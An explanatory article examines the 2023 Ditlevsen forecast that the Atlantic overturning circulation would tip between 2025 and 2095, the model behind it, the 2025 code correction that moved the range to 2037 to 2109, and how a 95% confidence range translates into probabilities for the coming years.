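# Reading climate projections given as a range of years: is a collapse forecast for "2025 to 2095" imminent?

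## Where did the range 2025 to 2095 come from, and where does it stand now?

Climate scientists can seldom predict the exact year of an event, so they often give a range of years with a confidence level. In July 2023, two researchers in Copenhagen estimated with 95% confidence that a large system of Atlantic currents would collapse between 2025 and 2095, and wrote of an "imminent collapse". Two years later they corrected an error in their code, and the range became 2037 to 2109. By then, newspapers and broadcasters around the world had reported the year 2025.

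### The currents

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is the system of currents that carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic and returns cold deep water south. Differences in density drive much of it. In the far north, salty water from the tropics loses heat to the air and gains salt left behind as sea ice forms, until it is dense enough to sink. It then flows south thousands of metres down and rises again mostly around Antarctica.

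Oceanographers measure the flow in sverdrups, or millions of cubic metres of water per second. RAPID, a line of moored instruments between the Bahamas and the Canary Islands, has recorded it continuously since 2004. The average there up to 2020 was 16.9 sverdrups, according to Keating's *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*, an explainer from the climate news site Carbon Brief. The water carries about 1.2 petawatts of heat north, which the scientist who leads RAPID compares to a million power stations. That heat is part of the reason British winters are much milder than those of Labrador, at a similar latitude in Canada, a comparison Kalvelage (2026) also makes in *A ‘monster web’ of ocean currents is set to collapse*. Winds bring heat to Europe too. The sinking water also takes carbon dioxide out of contact with the air and supplies the deep sea with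 oxygen.

News reports often call the AMOC the Gulf Stream. The Gulf Stream is only one part of it, a fast surface current driven largely by wind, and nobody expects it to stop. Susanne Ditlevsen, one of the two Copenhagen researchers, told The Conversation in *Atlantic collapse* that the confusion is harmful because people who know that the Gulf Stream cannot collapse may dismiss the whole warning as nonsense.

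Keating cites a 2025 modelling study in which the AMOC shuts down while the world keeps warming at a medium rate. In the simulation, cold extremes approach −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expects that a collapse would also push the tropical rain belt south and could weaken the African and Asian monsoons.

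### What it would mean to tip

Global warming hinders the sinking by making the surface water lighter, both by heating it and by diluting it with rain and melted ice. A weaker AMOC then brings less salt north, which makes the northern water lighter still. Because of this feedback, the decline might not stay gradual. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that this type of circulation can settle into either a strong or a weak state, and that enough fresh water can move it from the strong state to the weak one.

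The threshold between them is a tipping point, a limit beyond which a system moves to a different state and does not readily return. A chair tilted back a little drops onto its four legs again, but past a certain angle it falls over and stays down. Researchers are still studying how readily the AMOC could return after a collapse. In October 2026 the Danish newspaper Politiken, in *Opsigtsvækkende studie* (2026), reported on Danish research which concludes that a collapsed AMOC could recover its full strength.

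Scientists also disagree about whether warming will push the AMOC over such a threshold. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. They broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms, but disagreed about whether it will tip under any realistic amount of warming. In its 2021 report, the IPCC said with "medium confidence" that it does not expect an abrupt collapse before 2100.

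The date of an AMOC "collapse" can mean either the tipping time, which is the year the AMOC crosses the threshold, or the year the circulation has actually run down, which modellers often take to mean a flow below about 6 sverdrups. Keating reports that in recent simulations the two dates can be up to a century apart, or even more. René van Westen, an oceanographer at Utrecht University, gave her the example of a simulated AMOC that still carries 12 sverdrups in 2100 but is already on its way down. The Swedish weather agency SMHI's *Nordic report highlights risks linked to AMOC tipping* (2026) also separates the two dates, describing a crossing of the threshold before 2100, and a nearly complete collapse in the following century, as a serious possibility.

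The range 2025 to 2095 was for the tipping time, when the shutdown of the currents would start. This was easy to miss because the University of Copenhagen's press release for the study, *Gloomy climate calculation* (2023), announced that the currents "will shut down around the year 2060". Peter Ditlevsen, one of the study's two researchers, expects the shutdown to take decades once it starts. The range therefore doesn't predict when Europe would freeze, and a quiet 2025 was not much of a test of the forecast, since crossing the tipping point might not be visible straight away.

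### The "if" in the forecast

Every date of this kind also depends on an emissions scenario, which is a path for future greenhouse gas emissions that is assumed rather than predicted. Modellers choose several scenarios and calculate what would follow from each. In the IPCC's projections, for instance, the AMOC weakens by about 24% by 2100 if emissions are low (with models ranging from 4 to 46%) and by about 39% if they are very high (17 to 55%).

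According to the paper's abstract, the Copenhagen estimate holds "under the current scenario of future emissions", but the calculation includes no detailed emissions path. The researchers assumed that whatever pushes the AMOC towards its threshold began to grow in 1924 and will keep growing at the same steady rate. If people cut emissions sharply, that assumption fails and the estimated date no longer holds.

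Researchers currently put the threshold for collapse at around 4°C of global warming, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 8°C. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) argues that a single temperature may be the wrong way to think about the threshold. In its simulations, the AMOC stayed stable up to 5.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose very slowly, by half a part per million a year, but collapsed at about 2°C when carbon dioxide rose faster. The result comes from one model, but if it is right, the speed of warming helps determine whether there is a tipping time at all.

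### The 2023 paper

The range comes from *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a paper published in Nature Communications on 25 July 2023. Peter Ditlevsen, a climate physicist, wrote it with his sister Susanne Ditlevsen, a professor of statistics. Both work at the University of Copenhagen.

Direct measurements of the AMOC go back only to 2004, and researchers expect to need data until at least 2033 before they can separate the effect of climate change from natural swings. So the Ditlevsens used a fingerprint, a measurable stand-in for the strength of the circulation. They compared the sea surface temperature south of Greenland, where the AMOC delivers much of its heat, with the global mean. Monthly values run from 1870 to 2020.

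They searched those 150 years of temperatures for early-warning signals, which are statistical changes that may appear before a tipping point. The fluctuations grow larger, and each month becomes more like the one before it, because the system takes longer to recover from a disturbance. *The climate scientist's dilemma* (Harmsen, 2023) reports that Peter Ditlevsen explained the idea to a Danish weekly by comparing the system to the human body. A healthy body stays near 37 degrees in hot and cold weather, and wider swings are a sign that something is wrong. Both signals have been above their earlier level since about 1970.

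Others had found such signals before, but the siblings took the new step of estimating a date from them. They fitted a simple mathematical model of a system nearing a tipping point to the record, then ran it forward to see when it would tip. This gave a central estimate, the single most favoured year, and a 95% confidence interval, which they obtained by repeating the whole procedure on 1,000 simulated records. Other climate scientists doubt that such a model can represent an ocean, and Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, argue that the method cannot give a dependable date.

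### Three versions of the range

The estimate has existed in three forms, beginning with a preprint, the version that the authors posted before the journal's review.

| Version | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | 2057 | 2034 to 2128 |
| Published paper, July 2023 | 2057 for the best fit; 2050 as the mean of the simulated repeats | 2025 to 2095 |
| Corrected paper, August 2025 | 2065 for both | 2037 to 2109 |

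Only the middle version contains 2025. Between April and July 2023 the most likely year stayed at 2057, while the start of the range moved nine years earlier and the end 33 years earlier. The ends of the range were thus much less settled than its centre. Susanne Ditlevsen told The Conversation that the small probabilities at the extremes are notoriously hard to estimate, and that she and her brother found a collapse as early as 2025 "highly unlikely", even though it was the first year of their range.

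The range changed between the second version and the third because of a coding error. In *Author Correction*, published on 21 August 2025, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) report two errors in their code, only one of which affected the dates. To find the best-fitting tipping year, the program goes through the temperature record month by month and calculates how probable each step would be if the model were true. It splits each step into parts, and the last part should have used the later month's temperature, but the code partly used the earlier month's. Anders Gantzhorn Kristensen found this error. Correcting it moved the central estimate from 2057 to 2065 and the ends of the range by 12 and 14 years. The second error was in a check of how well the model fits the data.

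The paper also includes a second, simpler method as a check on the first. That method doesn't use the faulty step, and in the corrected paper it still gives 2057. The two estimates originally matched to the year but now differ by eight years. That gap is small compared with a range 72 years wide and doesn't overturn the result, but it makes the check somewhat less reassuring.

The authors placed the repaired code and an explanation of both errors in a university data archive on 13 September 2024, under the title *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, eleven months before the journal's notice. The journal has since replaced the figures and dates in the article, which no longer gives 2025 as a possible date for the collapse. It keeps the original version as a supplementary file.

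Anyone who reads about the paper will very likely still come across the old range. In August 2026 the University of Copenhagen's press release still had the AMOC collapsing "with 95 percent certainty" between 2025 and 2095, with no note of the correction, and EarthSky's *Atlantic Ocean current collapse by mid-century* still quoted it. In July 2026 a page of the World Climate Research Programme, an international body that coordinates climate science, still gave "any time from 2025 onwards" as a possible time for a collapse. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, a summary for journalists, has "as early as 2025, and no later than 2095", which leaves out the chance of a collapse outside the range. Keating's 2026 explainer has the corrected years.

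The correction changed the numbers but not the text around them. The abstract still places the collapse "around mid-century", though the central estimate is now 2065. The closing discussion still includes the statement that "we ought not to ignore such clear indicators of an imminent collapse". When the paper was first published in 2023, the range began two years ahead and the central estimate was 34 years ahead. At the end of 2026, the corrected range begins in a little over ten years and the central estimate is 39 years away. Whether "imminent" was the right word in 2023, and whether it is now, depends on what must be true of a range of years, or of the event it describes, for the word to fit.

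## How is a range of years like this calculated?

The Ditlevsens first estimated a single tipping year, then calculated how far off that estimate could be by chance, which gave them the range.

### A temperature record in place of the currents

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen started from the monthly surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of sea south of Greenland. They removed the effects of the seasons and global warming, which both change this temperature whatever the AMOC does. For the seasons, they subtracted the average January temperature from each January's temperature, and did the same for the other months. For global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the average temperature of the world's sea surface, because the far north warms faster than the rest of the planet. If the gyre warms by 0.5°C while the world's sea surface warms by 0.6°C, the result, called the fingerprint,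 falls by 0.7°C, which they take as a sign of a weaker AMOC.

They chose the factor of two by matching the fingerprint to a handful of more direct estimates of the flow between 1957 and 2004, which show a drop of 3 sverdrups. The best match was a factor of 1.95. Earlier researchers had subtracted the global mean only once, which would make the estimated tipping time 58 years later.

### A ball in a valley

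The Ditlevsens then assumed that the fingerprint behaves according to this equation:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

- X is the fingerprint in degrees, and dX is how much it changes during a short time dt.
- λ (lambda) is the distance to the threshold. It starts out negative, and the tipping point is at zero. It stands for whatever is pushing the AMOC, probably fresh water for the most part, but the method works without knowing what that is.
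- m is the value of the fingerprint at which the system tips when λ reaches zero.
- A sets how strongly the system reacts when X moves away from m.
- σ dB is the weather. B stands for Brownian motion, the mathematical name for a path made of random pushes, and σ (sigma) is the size of the pushes.

X is like the position of a ball in a landscape. While λ is negative, the bracket in the equation equals zero at two values of X, m + √(|λ|/A) and m − √(|λ|/A). The higher value is the floor of a valley, and if the weather pushes the ball a little way off, it rolls back. The lower value is the top of a ridge on the cold side of the valley, and a ball that gets over the ridge doesn't come back.

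As λ rises towards zero, the floor and the ridge move towards each other and the valley grows shallower. When λ reaches zero, they meet at m and the ball has nowhere to rest. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation. The equation contains no second valley, so it describes how the present state of the AMOC ends but not what comes after.

This equation can describe something as complicated as an ocean because any system that loses its resting place in this way approximately follows it when close enough to the threshold, whatever the system's details. The Ditlevsens also cite an older comparison of climate models, in which modellers slowly added fresh water to the North Atlantic. The simulated circulation weakened along the curve that the equation predicts, even some way from the threshold.

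Morr and colleagues list the values that the Ditlevsens' corrected code gives for A, σ and the other parameters. With these values, the equation describes the following valley.

| | 1924 | 2020 | 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley floor | 0.25°C | −0.53°C | −1.54°C |
| Top of the ridge | −3.33°C | −2.55°C | −1.54°C |
| Height of the ridge above the floor, relative to 1924 | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Time for a disturbance to shrink by about two-thirds | 4 months | 7 months | no recovery |
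| Share of one month's deviation that remains a month later | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Typical size of the swings (standard deviation) | 0.22°C | 0.29°C | no limit |

### Why the swings grow

The last three rows of the table are the early-warning signals, and they all follow from the valley getting shallower. Suppose the weather pushes the fingerprint half a degree below the valley floor. In the fitted model, the slope pulled it back at about 1.3°C per year in 1924, but only about 0.65°C per year in 2020. Disturbances therefore last longer, and each month's value resembles the next month's more closely, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation. New disturbances also arrive before the old ones have faded, so they add up and the swings grow, which raises the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

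Near the valley floor, the rate of recovery, α (alpha), equals 2√(A|λ|), so it falls to zero along with λ. The variance is σ²/(2α), and the autocorrelation from one month to the next is e to the power −α/12, so both rise as α shrinks.

A higher variance alone wouldn't prove much, because rougher weather would also make the swings bigger. When one of the paper's reviewers raised this, the Ditlevsens answered that variance and autocorrelation have to rise together, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. This is a useful check because, in the formulas, stronger pushes (a larger σ) raise only the variance, while a shallower valley raises both.

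To measure the signals, the Ditlevsens moved a 50-year window along the record. Within each window they first subtracted a straight line, so that a steady drift would not count as a swing. They then compared the results with the band of values expected if nothing had changed. Both signals moved outside that band around 1970. They calculated that a 50-year window can reveal the rise in variance well before the rise in autocorrelation, which would take about 75 years of data to detect at the same point.

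Detecting such signals takes long records. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, looked for them in a full climate model with added fresh water. They found up to 250 years of warning before the simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, compared with the 150 years of data the Ditlevsens had.

### From a signal to a year

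The signals show that λ has moved towards zero, but estimating a date also requires its speed. The Ditlevsens assume that λ stays constant until some starting year and then moves towards zero at a steady rate. The year it reaches zero is the tipping time.

The Ditlevsens estimated that year in two ways. The simpler method uses the measured variance. Rearranging the formulas above shows that the remaining distance to the threshold, multiplied by A, equals (σ² / (4 × variance))². They calculated this quantity for successive windows and fitted a straight line to the results, trying every starting year from 1910 to 1950 and windows of 45 to 65 years. The best fit came from a start in 1924 and a window of 55 years.

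On that line, the quantity is 2.34 in 1924 and falls by about 0.0176 a year, so it reaches zero after about 2.34 / 0.0176 = 133 years, in 2057.

The line had covered half the distance to the tipping point by about 1990. The last window, 1965 to 2020, is centred on about 1993, so the data support roughly the first half of the line and the rest is extrapolation. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes the same procedure in general form, fitting a straight line to the square of the recovery rate and extending it to zero.

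The second method, maximum likelihood, does not use windows. For any values of A and the number of years λ needs to reach zero, the equation gives the probability of each monthly step in the record. The method multiplies these probabilities together and picks the values that give the highest product. In the same way, someone who sees seven heads in ten tosses of a bent coin might conclude that it lands heads 70% of the time, because that value makes seven heads most probable.

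The method estimates σ and the original depth of the valley from the data before 1924. It then uses the later data to estimate A and the time from 1924 to the tipping point. That time comes out at 141 years, which puts the tipping point in 2065. The Ditlevsens prefer this method because it uses the data more efficiently, provided the equation is roughly right.

There is no exact formula for the probability of each step, because the slope of the valley is curved. The Ditlevsens used an approximation called Strang splitting, which divides the motion into a part with a straight slope and random pushes, and a curved leftover with no randomness. They split it this way because each part has an exact solution. For every month, the code applies half a step of the leftover, a full step of the straight part and another half step of the leftover. The coding error that the Ditlevsens later corrected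 was in the final half step.

Jensen, Cornelius and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Choosing optimal Strang splitting estimators of nonlinear stochastic differential equation models*, found that where one makes the split can matter a great deal on a limited record, though it makes no difference with unlimited, closely spaced data. In their simulations, splitting around the resting points, as the 2023 paper does, gave accurate results for models of the ball-and-valley type. So this approximation is probably not the method's weakest point.

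The Ditlevsens also added a penalty, which has more influence. When A is very small, the calculation divides by a number close to zero and becomes unstable, so the penalty steers the estimate away from small values of A. In this model small values of A go with late tipping times, so the penalty also steers the estimate away from late dates.

### From a year to a range

The same ocean could have produced a different record over the past 150 years. With different weather, the fingerprint would have fluctuated differently and the method would have given a different collapse year. The Ditlevsens used a procedure called a parametric bootstrap to estimate how much that year could vary.

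1. They took the fitted equation, with its tipping time in 2065, as if it were the truth.
2. They had a computer generate 1,000 artificial temperature histories from it, in monthly steps, each with its own random weather.
3. They ran the likelihood method on each history, as if it were the real record, and noted the year it gave.
4. They kept the middle 95% of the 1,000 years, which means dropping about 25 at each end.

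The remaining estimates range from 2037 to 2109, with a mean of 2065. The middle two-thirds fall between 2048 and 2082.

All 1,000 histories are constructed so that the valley disappears in 2065. A history gives an estimate of 2037 when chance makes the signals grow too fast, and 2109 when chance makes them grow too slowly. The width of the range, 72 years, is the size of the error that random weather can cause when everything else about the method is right. The 95% confidence level is how often such a procedure should produce a range that contains the true year if the model is correct. The range extends 28 years before the central estimate and 44 years after it because, when the signals change slowly, a small error in the slope of the line moves the point where it meets zero far into the future.

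The paper gives no range for the simpler method, so 2037 to 2109 comes only from the likelihood method. In their reply to the reviewers, the Ditlevsens gave a fourth range, 2021 to 2079, which starts two years before the paper was published.

### Tipping before the calculated year

The calculated year is when the valley disappears. The ball can leave earlier if several pushes in the same direction carry it over the ridge. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, distinguishes this noise-induced tipping from bifurcation-induced tipping, where the valley disappears.

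The Ditlevsens give a formula for how long one would have to wait for it on average, if the valley kept its current shape. The waiting time is

(π/√(A|λ|)) × exp(8|λ|^(3/2) / (3√A σ²))

The exponential makes the average wait extremely sensitive to the depth of the valley. With the fitted values, the wait is about 10,000 years for the valley as it is in 2020, 130 years for 2040 and 30 years for 2050. The formula is an approximation for weak noise and gets less accurate near the threshold, but the pattern is still clear. If the valley vanishes in 2065, tipping by chance is very unlikely in the 2020s and becomes a serious possibility in the 2040s. If it vanishes in 2037, the danger comes correspondingly sooner.

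This also limits how long the early-warning signals are useful. Measuring them takes 50 years of data, so once the average wait before tipping is shorter than that, the system may well tip during the measurement. The Ditlevsens put that point at λ ≈ −0.4, which on their line is about 20 years before the calculated year. When they simulated the approach to the threshold, a few of the ten histories they plotted tipped early.

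Each of the 1,000 estimates is for the year the valley disappears. The AMOC could in principle tip before then, even if the estimated year is exactly right, and the range does not allow for this.

### What the range takes for granted

The range depends on several assumptions, and one reviewer objected that the draft lacked any critical reflection on them. The Ditlevsens replied that anyone can calculate confidence after assuming a model, but "it is not possible to calculate the reliability of the model". They added caveats to the paper and acknowledged in its discussion that the uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work.

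The reviewers challenged the straight-line assumption most. Two of them questioned it, and one pointed out that global temperature has not risen in a straight line over the past 120 years. The Ditlevsens answered that a straight line is the natural choice for someone who doesn't claim to know what drives the AMOC. They added that the warming effect of carbon dioxide, which depends on the logarithm of its concentration, has grown at an almost steady rate since measurements began in the 1950s.

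That is a reasonable defence of the line up to now, but its future part depends on how much people emit. On the likelihood method's line, λ was 45 years from the tipping point in 2020. If λ then moved at half its past speed, the tipping time would be 2110, just outside the 95% range. At double speed, it would be about 2042. A more recent preprint by the Ditlevsens and two colleagues, which Jensen and colleagues cite, estimates a critical level of carbon dioxide instead of a year.

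The equation also has a built-in tipping point. As Morr and colleagues point out, no choice of values for A, m and σ removes it, so the method can return an early year or a very late one, but not "never". Other equations allow that result, and they may fit the record just as well.

Even if there is a threshold, the equation holds only if the AMOC is close enough to it. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, built a simple model with two separate regions where water sinks in the north, and found that the system followed the equation only when it was very close to a tipping point. Further away, the signals depended on which quantity he measured. The circulation in his model can also shut down in one region and continue in the other, and the signals can't be used to tell whether a coming collapse will be partial or full. The Ditlevsens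 accept in their discussion that the collapse might be only partial. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (2025) includes a test of the extrapolation on simulated data, in which a straight line fitted to data from too far before the tipping point gave the wrong tipping time.

The method also assumes that the ocean keeps pace, so that the ball stays near the floor of the valley as the valley changes. The deep ocean responds slowly, and Lohmann argues that greenhouse gases are changing too fast for most of the climate system to keep up. A system that lags behind can tip before its resting place disappears, which he and others call rate-induced tipping. Van Westen and colleagues say it is still unclear whether human-made warming could take the AMOC across a saddle-node threshold at all. If the AMOC tips in some other way, calculating when λ reaches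 zero does not give the year of tipping.

The method also assumes that the fingerprint follows the AMOC, that the old temperature measurements are good enough to show small changes in variance, and that the random pushes have kept the same strength since 1870. In the 1,000 repetitions, the Ditlevsens kept the starting year at 1924 and the penalty at its chosen size. Both choices came from the data, and a different 150 years of weather could have led to different ones, so the range leaves out the uncertainty in those two numbers.

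## What does a 95% range say about the next few years?

The corrected range, 2037 to 2109, gives very little information about the next few years. If someone reads it as a statement of probability, the chance that the AMOC reaches its threshold in the five years after 2026 is about 0.6%. Reading the original range, 2025 to 2095, the same way gives about 6%. However, the theory behind such ranges does not support reading them as statements of probability.

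### What the 95% refers to

The statistician Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of confidence intervals in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability* (1937). He imagined someone who makes many estimates, perhaps of a different quantity each time. For each estimate, this person collects data, uses a fixed procedure to calculate a lower and an upper limit, and states that the true value lies between them. If 95% of these statements are true in the long run, the limits form 95% confidence intervals.

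The 95% therefore describes the procedure, before any data come in. Neyman considered a finished calculation with limits of 1 and 2, and asked whether the true value has the same probability of lying between them. "The answer is obviously in the negative", he wrote. The true value is a fixed number, so it is either between them or not. He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank wins in the long run but can't tell how the gamblers have bet from seeing the ball stop at number 1.

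In the Ditlevsens' model, the AMOC reaches its threshold in a fixed but unknown year. If their method for calculating the range works as intended, 95% of the ranges it could have produced under different weather would contain that year. Morr and colleagues found in simulations that the method often doesn't work as intended.

Even if 95% of the possible ranges contain the true year, it doesn't follow that this one has a 95% chance of containing it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) call this mistake the fundamental confidence fallacy in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. The University of Copenhagen made it when it described the interval as "95 percent certainty", and experienced researchers make it too, according to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

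Morey and colleagues use a lost submarine to explain the problem. It is 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch exactly halfway along. The rescuers can see only two bubbles, each equally likely to have come from any point along the vessel. One way to locate the hatch is to say that it lies between the bubbles. This is a proper 50% procedure, because half the time one bubble comes from the front half and the other from the back half.

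If the two bubbles appear half a metre apart, they could have come from almost any part of the vessel, and the hatch is between them only about 5% of the time. If they appear nine metres apart, they must have come from near opposite ends, and the hatch is certainly between them. Both ranges are correct 50% confidence intervals, but once we know how far apart the bubbles are, it would be a mistake to give the hatch a 50% chance of being inside either range.

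The AMOC range has a related problem. All 1,000 simulated histories reach the threshold in 2065, but the estimates made from them run from 28 years too early to 44 years too late. If the estimate from the real data, also 2065, has an error of this kind, the same simulations would give a range for the true year of 2021 (if the estimate is 44 years too late) to 2093 (if it is 28 years too early).

That reversed range isn't obviously better than the published one, because it assumes the errors would be the same size whatever the true year, and in this model later years are harder to estimate. But it starts 16 years earlier, which matters a great deal to someone asking about the next few years. The simulations show how the method behaves when the true year is 2065. Using them to work out the probability of other years requires a further assumption.

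### Ranges that do give a probability

Working out how likely the true value is to lie inside a 95% confidence interval also requires a prior, a statement of how likely each value was before the data came in. The statistician Arthur Bowley pointed this out when Neyman first presented confidence intervals in 1934, and wondered whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". Morey and colleagues report that Bowley argued one can conclude only that either the true value is inside the limits or something improbable has happened. Judging which of these is more likely requires a prior.

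Bayesian statistics makes that judgement explicit. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible value. It multiplies each probability by how likely the data would be if that value were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A range that holds 95% of the result is a 95% credible interval. In the submarine example, suppose every position was equally likely at the start. Once the rescuers have seen two bubbles half a metre apart, the hatch is equally likely to be anywhere in a 9.5-metre stretch, so there is a 50% chance that it is in the middle half. Most people want this kind of statement from a confidence interval, but it holds only for someone who accepts the prior.

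Morr, Boers and colleagues made such a calculation for the AMOC, using the Ditlevsens' equation and temperature record. They replaced the penalty on small values of A with a prior that discourages them less strongly, and they treated all values of the other quantities, including the tipping time, as equally likely beforehand. The 95% credible interval is 2055 to 2512. The median is 2122, which is later than the end of the Ditlevsens' range. On this calculation, the chance of reaching the threshold before 2055 is 2.5%, and the chance for the next few years would be a tiny part of that.

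Most of the gap between the two results probably comes from the milder treatment of A rather than the change of theory, since the Ditlevsens' own procedure without the penalty gives a confidence interval that extends past 2800. The flat prior is also open to objection because it makes a year in the 2400s as plausible as one in the 2050s before anyone looks at the data. Someone who expects most of the warming this century may not accept that. Morr and colleagues use the 2055 to 2512 range to show how much the answer depends on choices that the data don't settle, not as a better forecast.

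Perezgonzalez (2017), in a comment on Morey and colleagues, suggests that the difference between the two kinds of interval may not matter in practice when the priors contain little information. Morey and colleagues accept this for the most common textbook case, the average of a bell-shaped population, where the two kinds coincide. The two kinds need not agree for the tipping time, because the method has to extend a trend decades beyond the data to estimate it.

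### The range read as a probability

Most readers will treat the range as a probability anyway. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen do too, to some extent, since their corrected paper describes 2037 to 2109 as when the transition is "most likely to occur". If that reading were right, what would it imply for particular years?

The range alone doesn't determine the probability of a collapse in the next few years, because many probability curves have 95% of their area between 2037 and 2109. The figures below illustrate one such curve and are not results from the paper.

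The curve has to put 2.5% of the probability before 2037, half before 2065 and 2.5% after 2109. An ordinary bell curve can't do this, because it is symmetrical and 2109 is further from 2065 than 2037 is. A log-normal curve, which is a bell curve with its late side stretched out, can. The chance of reaching the threshold by the start of year t is then

P(t) = Φ( ln((t − 1988) / 77) / 0.2306 )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The year 1988 has no physical meaning. It is simply the starting point from which the three dates are evenly spaced as ratios: they come 49, 77 and 121 years later, and each number is about 1.57 times the one before. The figure of 0.2306 sets the width.

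For 2030, for example, t − 1988 is 42. Dividing 42 by 77 gives 0.545, whose logarithm is −0.606. Dividing that by 0.2306 gives −2.63, and about 0.4% of a bell curve lies below that value.

The Ditlevsens also give a 66% range of 2048 to 2082, which can be used to check the curve. The curve's 66% range is 2050 to 2084, about two years later at both ends, which is close enough for this purpose.

The same method works for the original range, with a start at 1993.75, a median 56.25 years later and a width of 0.30. This puts the median at 2050, the mean of the original simulated estimates. The table compares both curves with the simpler assumption that every year in the range is equally likely and no other year is possible.

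| Chance of reaching the threshold before | Original range, curve | Original range, all years equal | Corrected range, curve | Corrected range, all years equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7% | 7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 2040 | 26% | 21% | 4% | 4% |
| 2050 | 50% | 36% | 17% | 18% |
| 2060 | 71% | 50% | 39% | 32% |
| 2080 | 92% | 79% | 78% | 60% |
| 2100 | 98% | 100% | 95% | 88% |

The correction moved the start of the range by 12 years but cut the chance of a collapse before 2030 to about a seventeenth of its earlier value. Early probabilities are this sensitive because they come from the thin tail of the curve, and they also depend on the curve's shape. The best-fitting year in the original paper was 2057, not 2050, and a log-normal curve with its median in 2057 gives a 5% chance by 2030 instead of 7%, and 16% by 2040 instead of 26%.

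### Two ways to misread it

Susanne Ditlevsen told The Conversation that people had misrepresented the range by giving every year in it the same probability. If every year were equally likely, the chance would be 1.4% in each of the 70 years of the original range. On the probability curve, the chance is about 0.7% in 2025, rises to 2.5% in the mid-2040s and falls to 0.2% in 2095.

Treating every year in the original range as equally likely gives a 7% risk before 2030, the same as the curve gives. The two match because the curve includes a 2.5% risk before 2025, which the equal-years reading leaves out. The larger error is in the middle of the century, where the equal-years reading makes the risk too low. For the corrected range, it also rules out crossing the threshold before 2037, although a 95% range leaves 5% outside, normally half at each end.

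The curve gives a 7% chance of collapse by 2030, or one in 14. Few people would call that extremely small for an event of this size. In reporting on the study, Harmsen wrote that the risk very early or very late in the range is extremely small, which fits the curve for 2025 alone. The 7% is uncertain, though, because the extremes of such a range are hard to estimate, as Susanne Ditlevsen has pointed out.

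The other common mistake is to take the first year as the forecast. On the original curve, the threshold was about three and a half times as likely to fall in a given year of the mid-2040s as in 2025. Earlier years are also possible, because 2.5% of the simulated estimates fall before the first year of the range. That 2.5% cutoff is a convention. If the Ditlevsens had put their 66% range in the headline result, the corrected forecast would start in 2048. On the illustrative curve, a 99% range would start around 2030. A journalist could write "as early as 2030", "as early as 2037" or "as early as 2048" from the same calculation.

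### The chance that remains

The table counts probability from the start of each curve, part of which lies in the past. The Ditlevsens' calculation uses temperatures up to 2020 and does not require the threshold to still be ahead. Nearly 2% of the original curve's probability falls before the paper's publication in July 2023.

Someone asking about the next few years wants to know the hazard, the probability that an event happens in the next period given that it hasn't happened yet. This can be very different from the probability, estimated well in advance, that the event happens in that period. A newborn has a small chance of dying at age 90, but someone who has reached 90 has a much larger chance of dying within the year.

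The hazard for a coming period is the probability that the AMOC reaches its threshold during that period, divided by the probability that it has not reached it before the period starts. The original curve gives a 4.0% probability of reaching the threshold by the end of 2026 and 9.9% by the end of 2031, a difference of 5.9 percentage points. If the AMOC has not reached its threshold by the end of 2026, the hazard for the next five years is 5.9 divided by the remaining 96.0, or about 6%. The corrected curve gives 0.16% and 0.76% for the same dates, so its hazard is 0.6%.

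| If the threshold is still ahead at the start of | Chance of reaching it within five years, original range | Chance of reaching it within five years, corrected range |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2037 | 14% | 4% |
| 2047 | 21% | 10% |
| 2057 | 25% | 17% |

The hazard rises for decades on both curves. In this model the AMOC gets closer to the threshold every year, so a long wait without tipping shouldn't reassure us. Nor would it mean that the AMOC is "overdue", since even if it hasn't tipped by 2057, the chance that it will do so in the next five years is at most one in four.

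The curve also leaves out tipping by chance before the valley disappears. With the fitted values and a threshold in 2065, the Ditlevsens' formula for the average wait gives a roughly 0.5% chance of this in the five years after 2026. Adding this to the 0.6% from the corrected curve gives a fairer figure of at least 1% for tipping of either kind, and it would be higher if the threshold is much closer than 2065. All these figures assume that the Ditlevsens' model is right.

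The calculation uses only one fact from the years since 2020, which is that the AMOC hasn't tipped. Those years have also added temperature data that a new estimate could use. Susanne Ditlevsen told The Conversation that each extra year of data allows a better estimate, and she told Harmsen that the tipping point gets easier to estimate as it comes closer. A range calculated from data up to 2026 could differ from both published ones, and it would be a better basis for estimating the hazard than a curve drawn through the old numbers.

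### What a quiet 2025 shows

The first year of the original range has now passed without any sign of a collapse, but this doesn't refute the forecast, which made that outcome almost certain. On the original curve, the AMOC had a 97% chance of getting to the end of 2025 without reaching its threshold. If it hadn't tipped by 1 January 2025, its chance of getting through that year without tipping was 99.3%.

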